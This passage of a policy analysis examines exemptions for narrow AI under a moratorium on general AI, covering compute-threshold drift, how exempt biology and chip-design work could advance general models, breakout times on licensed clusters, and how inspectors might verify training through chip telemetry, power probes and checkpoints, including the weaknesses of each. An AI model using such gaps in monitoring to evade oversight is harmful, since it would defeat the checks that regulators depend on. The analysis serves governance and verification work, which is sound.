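
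Heim and Koessler think a threshold for a particular field makes sense only if risk in that field rises with compute, and if so few developers can reach the threshold that a regulator can oversee them. They doubt that specialised biological tools meet either condition. Such tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general models, and their capabilities depend more on data quality. RoseTTAFold, for example, used about 270 times less compute than the order's biological threshold.

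Newer results make the case somewhat stronger for large sequence models. Hayes and colleagues found that ESM3 improved with scale, and Brixi and colleagues report similar patterns for DNA. But these results concern useful abilities. Evo 2's compute figure doesn't reflect its developers' decision to leave certain viruses out of the training data, which affects the danger more directly than compute does. A separate limit for biology could help keep an exemption from covering general models, but it would do much less to prevent misuse.

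### How a fixed limit drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

years = log 10 ÷ log g

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP will take 10^24 after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6, the same drop happens in about 1.3 years. Anyone could then train a model with that ability under a cap of 10^24 FLOP without an exemption.

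Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including one from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and another from the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on science questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looks directly for newer models that match older ones with less compute, but calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few examples.

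| Evidence | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| 231 language models | About 2.7 times (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Prices of open models | 3.22 times (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) | 2.0 years (1.2 to 5.3) |
| Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Median about 10 times (2 to 400) | 1.0 year (0.4 to 3.3) |

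The price estimate removes the effect of cheaper hardware, but it measures the cost of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study in which the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Of these figures, this one applies most closely to the software that reads medical scans, though the study used everyday photographs.

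The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. It cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over about a decade, but suggests that the gain could be only 20 times for models trained with 10^16 FLOP. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Because this kind of progress comes in jumps, a regulator who assumed a steady threefold fall could overestimate progress for years and then suddenly underestimate it.

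Even so, drift matters little in a short pause. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months. Over ten years it would fall by a factor of 59,000, and an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need less than RoseTTAFold did. The ten-year figure is not a reliable forecast, particularly if a moratorium also restricts research on algorithms, but even a small fraction of that reduction would make any fixed cap ineffective.

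Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, even though it doesn't change how many FLOP a training run uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) uses estimates that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.3 times. At those rates, a given ability would become ten times cheaper to train in about 1.7 years, so more organisations could afford it and inspectors would have more sites to watch.

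### Lowering the limit over time

A regulator can lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms, but this makes the problem worse for narrow systems. If a moratorium began with a cap of 10^25 and lowered it by a factor of three each year, a training run the size of Evo 2's would exceed the cap after about 16 months, or after 10 months if the cap fell sixfold each year. Biological models may become more efficient too, but there is little reason to expect them to do so at the same rate as language models. Biologists who hardly needed an exemption at first could therefore find it essential by the second year.

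In comments for the Institute for Law & AI on a California report, Weil and colleagues expect any fixed compute threshold to become obsolete. They recommend that a law name a competent body to update the threshold and schedule regular reviews. They also recommend stating the law's purpose, so that the body can't extend the law to unrelated systems. MIRI's draft lets the director-general change its thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it.

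Fast changes of this kind let a regulator respond when it learns of a better algorithm, but they are hard on a laboratory that has spent a year preparing a data set. Drafters could set and review the limit for narrow systems separately, so that it doesn't fall automatically with the general cap. They could also let a developer finish an approved run under the limit in force when the run began, unless the reason for the change also applied to that run.

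## How exempt work can advance general AI

Compute limits and definitions control which systems a developer may build, but they have much less control over what people learn while building them or what an exempt system does for other projects. An exempt project could speed up general AI by producing a method that works elsewhere, growing into a general system, or being combined with other narrow systems. It could also make AI chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient, or keep money and skilled staff in the industry.

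### Methods that move between fields

Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer as a way to translate English into German and French. Most earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later, and nearly all large language models since have used some version of it.

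"Attention Is All You Need" estimates that its largest translation model took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of MIRI's Monitored Threshold. A moratorium based only on compute would not have covered it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They want to restrict research as well as training, partly because they worry that the next such jump may come with little warning.

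Work on translation also helped to produce the design of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a 2017 translation system in which one component sends each sentence fragment to a few of thousands of specialised networks. This "mixture of experts" allowed a model to hold about 1,000 times more parameters without a matching rise in computation.

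A more recent example is GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a specialised mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a separately trained model scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. GRPO uses less memory than an older method because it doesn't need an extra model to predict the scores. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, its general reasoning model. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO a key technique for improving reasoning in language models.

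Biology has mostly borrowed AI methods rather than supplied them. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), biological foundation models take their architecture and much of their terminology from language models. *From Sentences to Sequences* (Liu, Shen and Chen, 2025) adds that biologists also adopted piece-by-piece sequence generation and the measures for judging the results. Evo 2 comes closest to an exception. Its design combines attention with convolutional layers, and its developers found that it handled long DNA sequences much better than a standard transformer. If the design worked as well on long documents, chatbot developers would want it. But it descends from Hyena, which researchers first presented in 2023 as a language model.

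Many problems in biology also have no close equivalent in text. DNA has no spaces or punctuation, so a developer must decide whether to divide it into single letters, strings of fixed length or fragments that the model learns. Liu and colleagues think the internal structure of biological sequences differs fundamentally from that of human language. An exemption for protein and DNA models would therefore probably yield fewer methods for general AI than one for translation or mathematics. However, the record is short, and a single design as useful as the transformer would matter more than hundreds used only in biology.

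### Domain models that become broader

A protein model could gradually gain new tasks, then text input, then the ability to plan, until it was no longer narrow. Several recent projects aim for such breadth. The model in *SciReasoner* (2025) handles ordinary language, DNA, RNA, proteins, small molecules and materials. It can predict properties, design sequences and extract knowledge from text, and its developers say it moves beyond "narrow, discipline-specific solutions". *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a later version that explains its predictions in words, and compares it with general models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) describes work toward a "one model fits all" system for the natural sciences that relies more on the notation of chemistry and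 biology than on prose.

Developers often reach this breadth from the other direction, by specialising a general model. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BioMatrix*, started from two small versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's general language model. They added codes for the shapes of molecules and proteins to its vocabulary and trained it on another 304.4 billion tokens of scientific and general data. They report that it matched or came close to the best available systems on 77 of 80 tasks. For the larger version, with 4 billion parameters, the further training took about

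6 × 4 × 10^9 × 304.4 × 10^9 ≈ 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP

MIRI's draft would not require anyone to report a training run the size of BioMatrix's. The run started from a general model that Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, using more than 100 times as much compute. Almost all of the compute behind this apparent biology model therefore went into general training. The 80 tasks used to test BioMatrix all concern molecules or proteins, so the results give little indication of whether it became better or worse at anything else.

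Joining a language model to a biological one does not always combine their abilities. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser et al., 2026) tested six systems that connect the two. One of them, BioReason, predicts a disease from Evo 2's internal representation of a DNA sequence and written facts about the gene. When the researchers shuffled the DNA, its accuracy stayed at 84.7 per cent. When they paired one case's DNA with another's text, the answer followed the text 97.9 per cent of the time. BioReason-Pro, which uses the protein model ESM3, followed the text in 99.7 per cent of such conflicts. Simple statistical tests showed that Evo 2 and ESM3 supplied useful information, but the combined systems made little use of it.

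The other four systems did depend on their biological inputs. ChatNT recognises certain signals in DNA, and when Fang and colleagues shuffled the sequence, its accuracy on one task fell from 98.8 per cent to 50.2 per cent, no better than guessing. When C2S-Scale's list of active genes conflicted with a written description, it followed the list 93.7 per cent of the time. Depending on biological data makes a system better at biology, but none of the six gives much reason to think that adding a DNA model makes a language model more generally capable. The results for BioReason do give a regulator reason to look beyond a product's biological inputs, since the language model may account for nearly all of the product's performance.

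A model can also pick up unexpected abilities from narrow data. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA, could infer an abstract rule from examples. They wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, such as flipping every digit. In each trial, they used two randomly chosen DNA letters to stand for 0 and 1, and gave Evo 2 up to 128 examples and a new string to apply the rule to. With 128 examples, the two larger versions answered correctly more than 40 per cent of the time, well above the score for guessing the most common answer. A Qwen3 language model trained with slightly more compute than Evo 2 scored nearly 35 per cent when random digits stood for 0 and 1.

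Breslow and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that Evo 2 is the better learner. Their unusual format may have favoured Evo 2, and the language model did far better with ordinary 0s and 1s. The experiment weakens the assumption that a model trained only on DNA can do only biology. But it is poor evidence of a path to general AI, because the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 did hardly any better than the 7-billion-parameter version, and neither can follow a request in English.

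### Training in one subject and improving in another

For a clinical assistant, it matters more whether specialist training improves the underlying general model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They then ran a controlled experiment, training a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems alone, once by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

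| Test | Before training (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health-care exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics considerably improved the model's performance in science and programming, although the researchers gave it no problems in either subject. Training it to imitate solutions improved its performance in science but made it worse at programming and following instructions. The same number of FLOP can therefore make a model more specialised or more generally capable, depending on the training method, and a rule that treats all further training alike would not account for this difference.

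Yang and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the subject. They used GRPO to train copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, each on 5,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on science improved from 41.8 to 62.6 per cent in mathematics, close to the 66.3 per cent scored by the copy trained on mathematics. But its score on logic problems rose only from 22.3 to 25.9 per cent, while the copy trained on logic scored 97.7 per cent.

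Some of these gains may reflect better answering technique rather than better reasoning. Training on mathematics raised the small model's science score from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent, but random guessing would score about 25 per cent because each question has four choices. Before this training, the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics during pretraining, and that practice in other fields brought out what it had learned. If so, the training draws out abilities that a general model already has but a protein model trained from scratch lacks.

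Neither experiment trained a model on medicine, so the effect of medical training on other skills remains uncertain. The nearest evidence is for the reverse effect, where training on mathematics produced a small gain on health-care questions. Still, an exempt company could choose its training to improve other skills as well. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studies language-model agents that developers train in a few simulated environments and then use in many others. It recommends choosing environments that contain plenty of information and require complex planning, and having the model think step by step. A simulated hospital, with records to read and appointments, tests and drugs to arrange, would be a good example of such an environment. A regulator could respond by testing an exempt assistant on programming and other unrelated subjects before and after its medical training, and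 asking the developer to explain any large gain.

### Many narrow systems under one controller

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that a collection of fairly narrow systems could amount to general intelligence even if no single system is general. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services and compares it to a company, where specialists in chemistry, finance and engineering together do work that none could do alone.

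In Drexler's model, software represents each task and each available service as a long list of numbers, so that a task lies close to the services suited to it. A controller passes each task to the nearest service. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that trains a new model to fill the gap. Other services break large jobs into parts and coordinate the work. Matching tasks to services takes little computation. Drexler cites a program that could pick the 100 closest entries from more than 10 million in about a thousandth of a second on one processor.

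Drexler presented the model as a safer alternative to a single AI agent with its own goals, not as a way around a ban. But a regulator who examined one service at a time might exempt every service in such a collection, unless the moratorium had a rule on combined systems, like the one in the European Commission's draft guidelines.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the argument but objects that Drexler neglected foundation models. His report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, but companies now tend to adapt one large pretrained model to many tasks, as in BioMatrix and Penda's AI Consult. Drexler has since restated his CAIS model with language models in mind, in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems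 of services.

The objection makes the loophole look smaller, because the controller is usually a general language model and a moratorium already restricts new ones. But a company could still connect a general model from before the pause to hundreds of new exempt tools. It is uncertain how much more capable this would make the old model. The tools would let it do more in each field, but its own judgement would still limit which long projects it could manage.

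The independent writer Gwern Branwen doubts that exempt systems would remain tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool AI gives a person information or advice, while an agent AI acts on its own conclusions. Branwen expects competition to favour agents, for economic reasons and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole job by at most

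maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ h

If human checking takes up half the time a job needs, better software can at most double the job's speed. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Branwen gives the example of chess, where human players working with programs at first won games by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 their own mistakes increasingly decided the result. Breast screening could face similar pressure. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so a clinic that wanted to save much more time would have to let the software clear some women without a radiologist reading their scans.

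The second argument is that an agent can choose what to learn from. A system that picks its own next experiment can learn more from the same budget than one given a fixed set of data. Branwen cites gains of 50 per cent or more from adaptive designs in statistics. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. Branwen acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

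*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are deliberately making their models more like agents because customers want it. It adds that engineers cannot keep a model docile just by wanting it to be, since training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven behaviour.

These arguments are persuasive about autonomy but less so about generality. Screening software that clears scans without a radiologist still can't do anything else, and a system that runs its own protein experiments need not be able to write software. Language models also acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. Branwen accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and an exemption could require human approval of each decision. The main drawback is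 that medical tools would be slower and more expensive, and companies would keep asking the regulator to waive the requirement.

### AI that improves chips and algorithms

The best-known narrow systems for designing AI chips and algorithms are AlphaChip and AlphaTensor, both from Google. AlphaChip arranges large components, such as blocks of memory, in a chip's layout. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs, the chips it uses to train its Gemini models. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip's layouts for parts of its latest TPU had about 6 per cent less wiring length than its engineers' layouts.

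Other chip designers dispute how much of an advance this is. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that an older search technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Google replied that Kahng's team had skipped the pretraining on earlier chips and used far less computing power than the original work. *Nature* investigated and kept the original paper, with an addendum. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that the tool is useful, but a comparison with Google's own engineers doesn't show how much it adds to commercial software. Shorter wires also don't translate directly into cheaper training.

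AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer steps. It found methods that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than common ones on two particular chips. If matrix multiplication took 80 per cent of a training run and became 15 per cent faster, the whole run would take about 10 per cent less time. AlphaTensor also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method and 49 for a method from 1969. That method works only in an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for training AI.

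The clearest published case of AI helping to develop a large general model involved a general system rather than a narrow one. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write and improve programs. It sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. MIRI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which amounts to a 1 per cent saving about every three days.

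Small savings can still add up. Twenty independent savings of 5 per cent each would cut the cost of training by 64 per cent, although in practice later savings tend to overlap with earlier ones. Drexler expected many specialised tools to automate AI research, each doing part of the work, and thought that this could lead to rapid improvement without any single general agent. The argument is theoretical, but it shows how any test applied to one system at a time could miss the combined effect of many.

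That weakness matters for the precursor list in S. 5493, which covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research. The list probably would not cover AlphaChip or AlphaTensor, because neither gain is obviously great and a court might not count chip layout as AI research. AlphaEvolve is more likely to be covered, mainly because it can work on a wide range of research problems and less because of its 1 per cent saving. The MIRI draft's research limits would cover Google's use of AlphaChip for TPUs, and probably AlphaTensor's work on methods for AI chips. They would also restrict engineers who did the same work by hand, which makes sense if the concern is cheaper training.

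A ban on the tools would be too broad, since MediaTek has used AlphaChip in developing chips for mobile phones, and faster matrix multiplication helps weather forecasters and film animators. Drafters could allow chip-layout software but prohibit its use on chips for AI data centres. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can use a faster method once it is published.

### Money, staff and suppliers

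An exemption might also keep the industry ready to resume work on general AI quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced research. If medical AI keeps them in practice, a government that left the agreement could move them back to general models immediately. If no AI work were permitted, some would change professions and their knowledge would go out of date.

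The same argument applies to suppliers. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled both the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Their draft preserves both so that people can keep using current AI systems. Orders from exempt projects would help keep factories open and engineers employed, whatever happened to the existing chips.

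The claim that exempt work would advance general AI is untested, because no country has stopped general AI while exempting narrow AI. A few careers and companies make it plausible. Jakob Uszkoreit and Aidan Gomez both helped introduce the transformer. Uszkoreit later co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines, and Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds general language models. In 2025, Demis Hassabis was running both Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $600 million that year. These examples show that narrow and general AI share skills and leaders, but Isomorphic's investors were funding drug research, and no public evidence suggests that their money supported Google's general model, Gemini.

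Permitted work could also make a moratorium more stable. Researchers with legal jobs have less reason to move to a country outside the agreement or join a secret project, and inspectors can find them more easily. A company that depends on income from exempt medical products also has a reason to comply, because a regulator could withdraw the exemption. Whether these effects outweigh the faster restart probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Over six months, few people would lose their skills anyway, but after 20 years a country without exempt work might have hardly anyone left who had trained a large model.

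### How the evidence ranks

The evidence is strongest for the transfer of methods, since the transformer and GRPO both moved from specialised models to general ones with large effects. Broadening has the next strongest evidence. Controlled experiments show that training a model in one subject can improve its performance in others, but all of these experiments started from a general language model. Tools for chips and algorithms rank third because their benefits are real but small or disputed. The case for combination under one controller rests mostly on theory, and the case for the retention of staff and investment rests only on plausible argument.

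The training method behind a narrow AI system can be reused in other fields, even if the system itself never becomes general. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest programs in each. It needed a separately trained network for each game and never learned to do anything else. DeepMind later adapted its training method for AlphaTensor, and in 2024 combined it with a language model in AlphaProof, which helped to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a silver medallist.

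## Checking that exempt computing is used as declared

The chips that train a protein model can also train a language model, often with similar software. Under a moratorium with no exemptions, any large training run that inspectors discover is illegal. Once the law permits some medical or scientific runs, inspectors also have to work out what each model is learning. They must do so quickly, because a large cluster can finish a prohibited run in days.

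### Breakout time

Breakout means a rapid move from permitted activity to a prohibited training run before others can respond. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, and two years to perform 10^24, its Strict Threshold. The formula is

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

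where utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. The calculation assumes 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic".

Suppose a government licenses 10,000 H100s for medical work. That is 625 times as many chips, so at the same rate per chip they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^25 in just under 12 days. The table extends the calculation to other clusters, assuming large clusters are as efficient as small ones.

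| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Real runs would probably take longer. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need nearly three days to reach 10^24 operations and 29 days to reach 10^25. Large clusters also lose time to faulty chips and communication between chips. If half the chips continued their medical work, the times would double. The operator would also need working code and a suitable data set for the general model, which could take months to prepare.

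These figures measure how fast an operator could break the law, not how fast it could build something dangerous. Ten thousand H100s could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a model that already exists, in about four days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips about four months.

Even so, occasional inspections would not be enough. Under the MIRI draft, countries update their chip registers every 90 days, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete seven runs of 10^25 FLOP. The draft also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If the trip took the full 12 hours, they would have to land within 16 hours of the start of a 28-hour run to interrupt it. The draft requires continuous on-site verification, which would matter much more than the travel time.

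A regulator can lengthen the breakout time by licensing fewer chips. A training run the size of Evo 2's, the largest biological one described so far, would take 2.6 days on 10,000 H100s and 26 days on 1,000, so a biology institute that can wait a month doesn't need the larger cluster. With 1,000 chips, a general run of 10^25 FLOP would take 117 days, giving inspectors far more time to notice it. But the institute could still train a general model as large as its approved DNA model in the same 26 days.

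### What chip activity reveals

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether inspectors could recognise training without seeing any code or data. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, and recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

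At that error rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms each time the program checked them all. Inspectors could repeat the checks to rule out some of these false alarms, or make the program less sensitive and risk missing real training. They also need tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings, because the chips' owner controls the software that reports them.

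Inspectors can depend less on the owner if they use their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference (running finished models) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. The method requires physical access and probably a permanent presence on site, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on other types of chip.

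Neither study tested ways to identify what a model was learning. Rahman and Tajdari's training category includes small image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Either program would presumably label a protein model's training run as training, which the developer would already have declared. These methods suit a rule that lets people run existing models but forbids them to train large new ones. They help much less at a site licensed to train models.

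The closest evidence on telling different kinds of training apart comes from an older paper, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Programs tried to identify which of 26 neural networks a chip was training, using a minute of readings from the chip, and the best program was right 93 per cent of the time. The networks included image and language models, as well as DimeNet and SchNet, which *Benchmarking Resource Usage for Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2022) describes as designs for molecular research.

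This suggests that a chemistry model can leave a different trace from a language model. But the networks were small (DimeNet has about 2 million parameters), the programs had already seen examples of all 26, and nobody was trying to disguise the work. The networks also differed in design, whereas many large protein models use the same transformer design as language models. Because a chip's workload depends heavily on a model's size and structure, the traces of large protein and language models may be much harder to tell apart. *Minos* (2026), a study of computing clusters, profiled language models during training, but it profiled a protein-folding program only while running a finished model. None of these studies compared large protein and language models during training.

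Inspectors might do better by checking for one approved activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method in which the inspector gets temporary access to the hardware, records the electrical signature of the permitted work and later looks for departures from it. The method might suit training a protein model, which repeats similar operations for days or weeks. But the declared work in the study was running finished models and leaving the chip idle, so someone would first have to test the method on permitted training. The inspector would also need a new recording whenever the developer substantially changed the code.

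### Inspecting the project itself

Inspectors cannot yet tell from chip activity whether a model is narrow, so they would have to examine its code, data and abilities. The table compares the main kinds of evidence. The assessments of chip location and activity draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 monitoring and enforcement methods. The other assessments are inferences from how the MIRI draft would work.

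| Evidence | Does it separate narrow from general training? | What it could expose | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | No, because the developer supplies it | Research plans | Usable now |
| Training code | Partly: it shows the model's size, inputs and any base model | Trade secrets | Experts can review it on site now |
| Training data | Usually for biological sequences; poorly for text | Patient records, commercial data | Possible now, but laborious |
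| Approved techniques | No, because many work for both | New methods | Needs an agreed list |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Increasingly, as the model learns | The model and any records it has memorised | Tests exist but can miss abilities |
| Finished model's abilities | Yes in clear cases, but only after training | The same as checkpoints | The same as checkpoints |
| Chip location | No | Very little | Near-term |
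| Chip activity | Not reliably | Little from built-in readings; possibly more from physical probes | Usable now if the operator cooperates |

Training data is the best evidence that a project is building a protein model as declared. A program can check that the files contain amino acid sequences, and many of these come from public databases, so the inspection need not reveal much confidential information. A clinical assistant is harder to check because it learns from doctors' notes and medical guidelines. Inspectors would have to read some of the most sensitive data in any exempt project, and it would tell them much less about the model's likely abilities than protein data would.

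The code would show whether the developer started from a general model, as BioMatrix's developers did. It would be less useful for judging a transformer trained from scratch, because the central parts of the program can be almost the same for proteins and text. The draft's list of approved techniques has a similar limitation, because a listed method may work equally well for a chatbot.

To check a system that designs AI chips, inspectors would need to know which chips its owner planned to use it on. Its code and data would not be enough, because the concern is that it could make training other models cheaper.

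Checkpoints let inspectors stop the training of a model that is becoming too general. On 10,000 H100s, every hour of training adds about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the Monitored Threshold, so inspectors would need to test each checkpoint within hours or have the developer pause the run during testing. The draft also lets the agency approve a set of small changes in advance, so that a developer can adjust its training procedure without applying again.

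Inspectors also need to know that the chips used the approved code and data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) distinguishes between checking that a declaration is true and checking that the declared work is allowed. A company might truthfully declare that it is training on a million medical textbooks, and officials could still disagree about whether the result would be narrow. But approving a protein dataset would be useless if the company then used something else.

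The draft treaty would check declarations by having some of the declared work rerun. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) explains that a chip owner would provide enough information for someone else to repeat a small piece of the job and compare the results. Ansari describes a related proposal that Yonadav Shavit made in 2023. Chips would regularly save snapshots of the model's parameters and record a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later use a computing cluster that both sides trusted to check the developer's account of the training against a sample of these records.

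Ansari thinks such proofs of training still need research. The draft also cites broader studies of verification by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, and the readings built into chips provide only one. "We're not totally sure what to do," Scher said of the field in his talk.

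### Patient records and trade secrets

The MIRI draft requires supervision, logging and protection against copying whenever the agency's staff examine training data. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues mention health information and trade secrets as things these rules should protect. But the agency can refuse the run if the developer doesn't give staff enough access.

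The agency would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and the draft doesn't specify whether this could include code or data. If it did, an American hospital might have to let a foreign official read its patients' records, and a Chinese drug company might have to show its unpublished molecules to an American official. Removing patients' names would help, but a rare diagnosis and a few dates can still identify someone.

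Many hospitals would avoid this problem because their training runs would be too small to report. It would mostly affect large medical models trained on text and records from many hospitals, and these models are also the most likely to need an exemption.

The draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive facilities, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. But it defines sensitivity in terms of national security, so a hospital might not qualify. If the agency cannot get enough assurance about how a large cluster is being used, the chips must stay off. A privacy dispute could therefore shut down the computers a hospital uses to run existing models, as well as those it wants to use for training.

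Better hardware may eventually reduce the conflict. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into. According to Ansari, it could let a developer prove that a run stayed below a compute limit, or did not use a forbidden data set, without revealing the model or the data. Inside this protected area, an agreed program could in principle check medical records for unrelated material and report only the result. But Ansari says the technology needs more research before regulators can rely on it, and the versions the review covers do not yet support work spread across many AI chips.

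Physical monitoring has its own privacy risks. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and that some have reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A power probe meant only to recognise training would need strict limits on what it records and who can analyse the recordings.

Until the technology improves, each country's own inspectors could examine identifiable records and show foreign inspectors only the code, summary statistics and an anonymised sample. This would protect patients better, but each government would have to trust the other's inspectors, which the draft tries to avoid.

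### Separate and shared facilities

The draft asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixed facilities may be harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that separating them could cause more inconvenience than it saves. The draft does not require separate buildings for exempt projects, but there are good reasons to consider requiring them.

In a facility reserved for medical training, inspectors would have a short list of approved programs and data sets to check. They could get clearance to handle health records, and they wouldn't see the work of unrelated customers. The regulator could also match the number of chips to the approved projects. If a drug company rented 1,000 licensed H100s in a data centre with 100,000, the operator could use the whole site to train a general model. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take 28 hours, compared with 117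 days on the 1,000 licensed chips.

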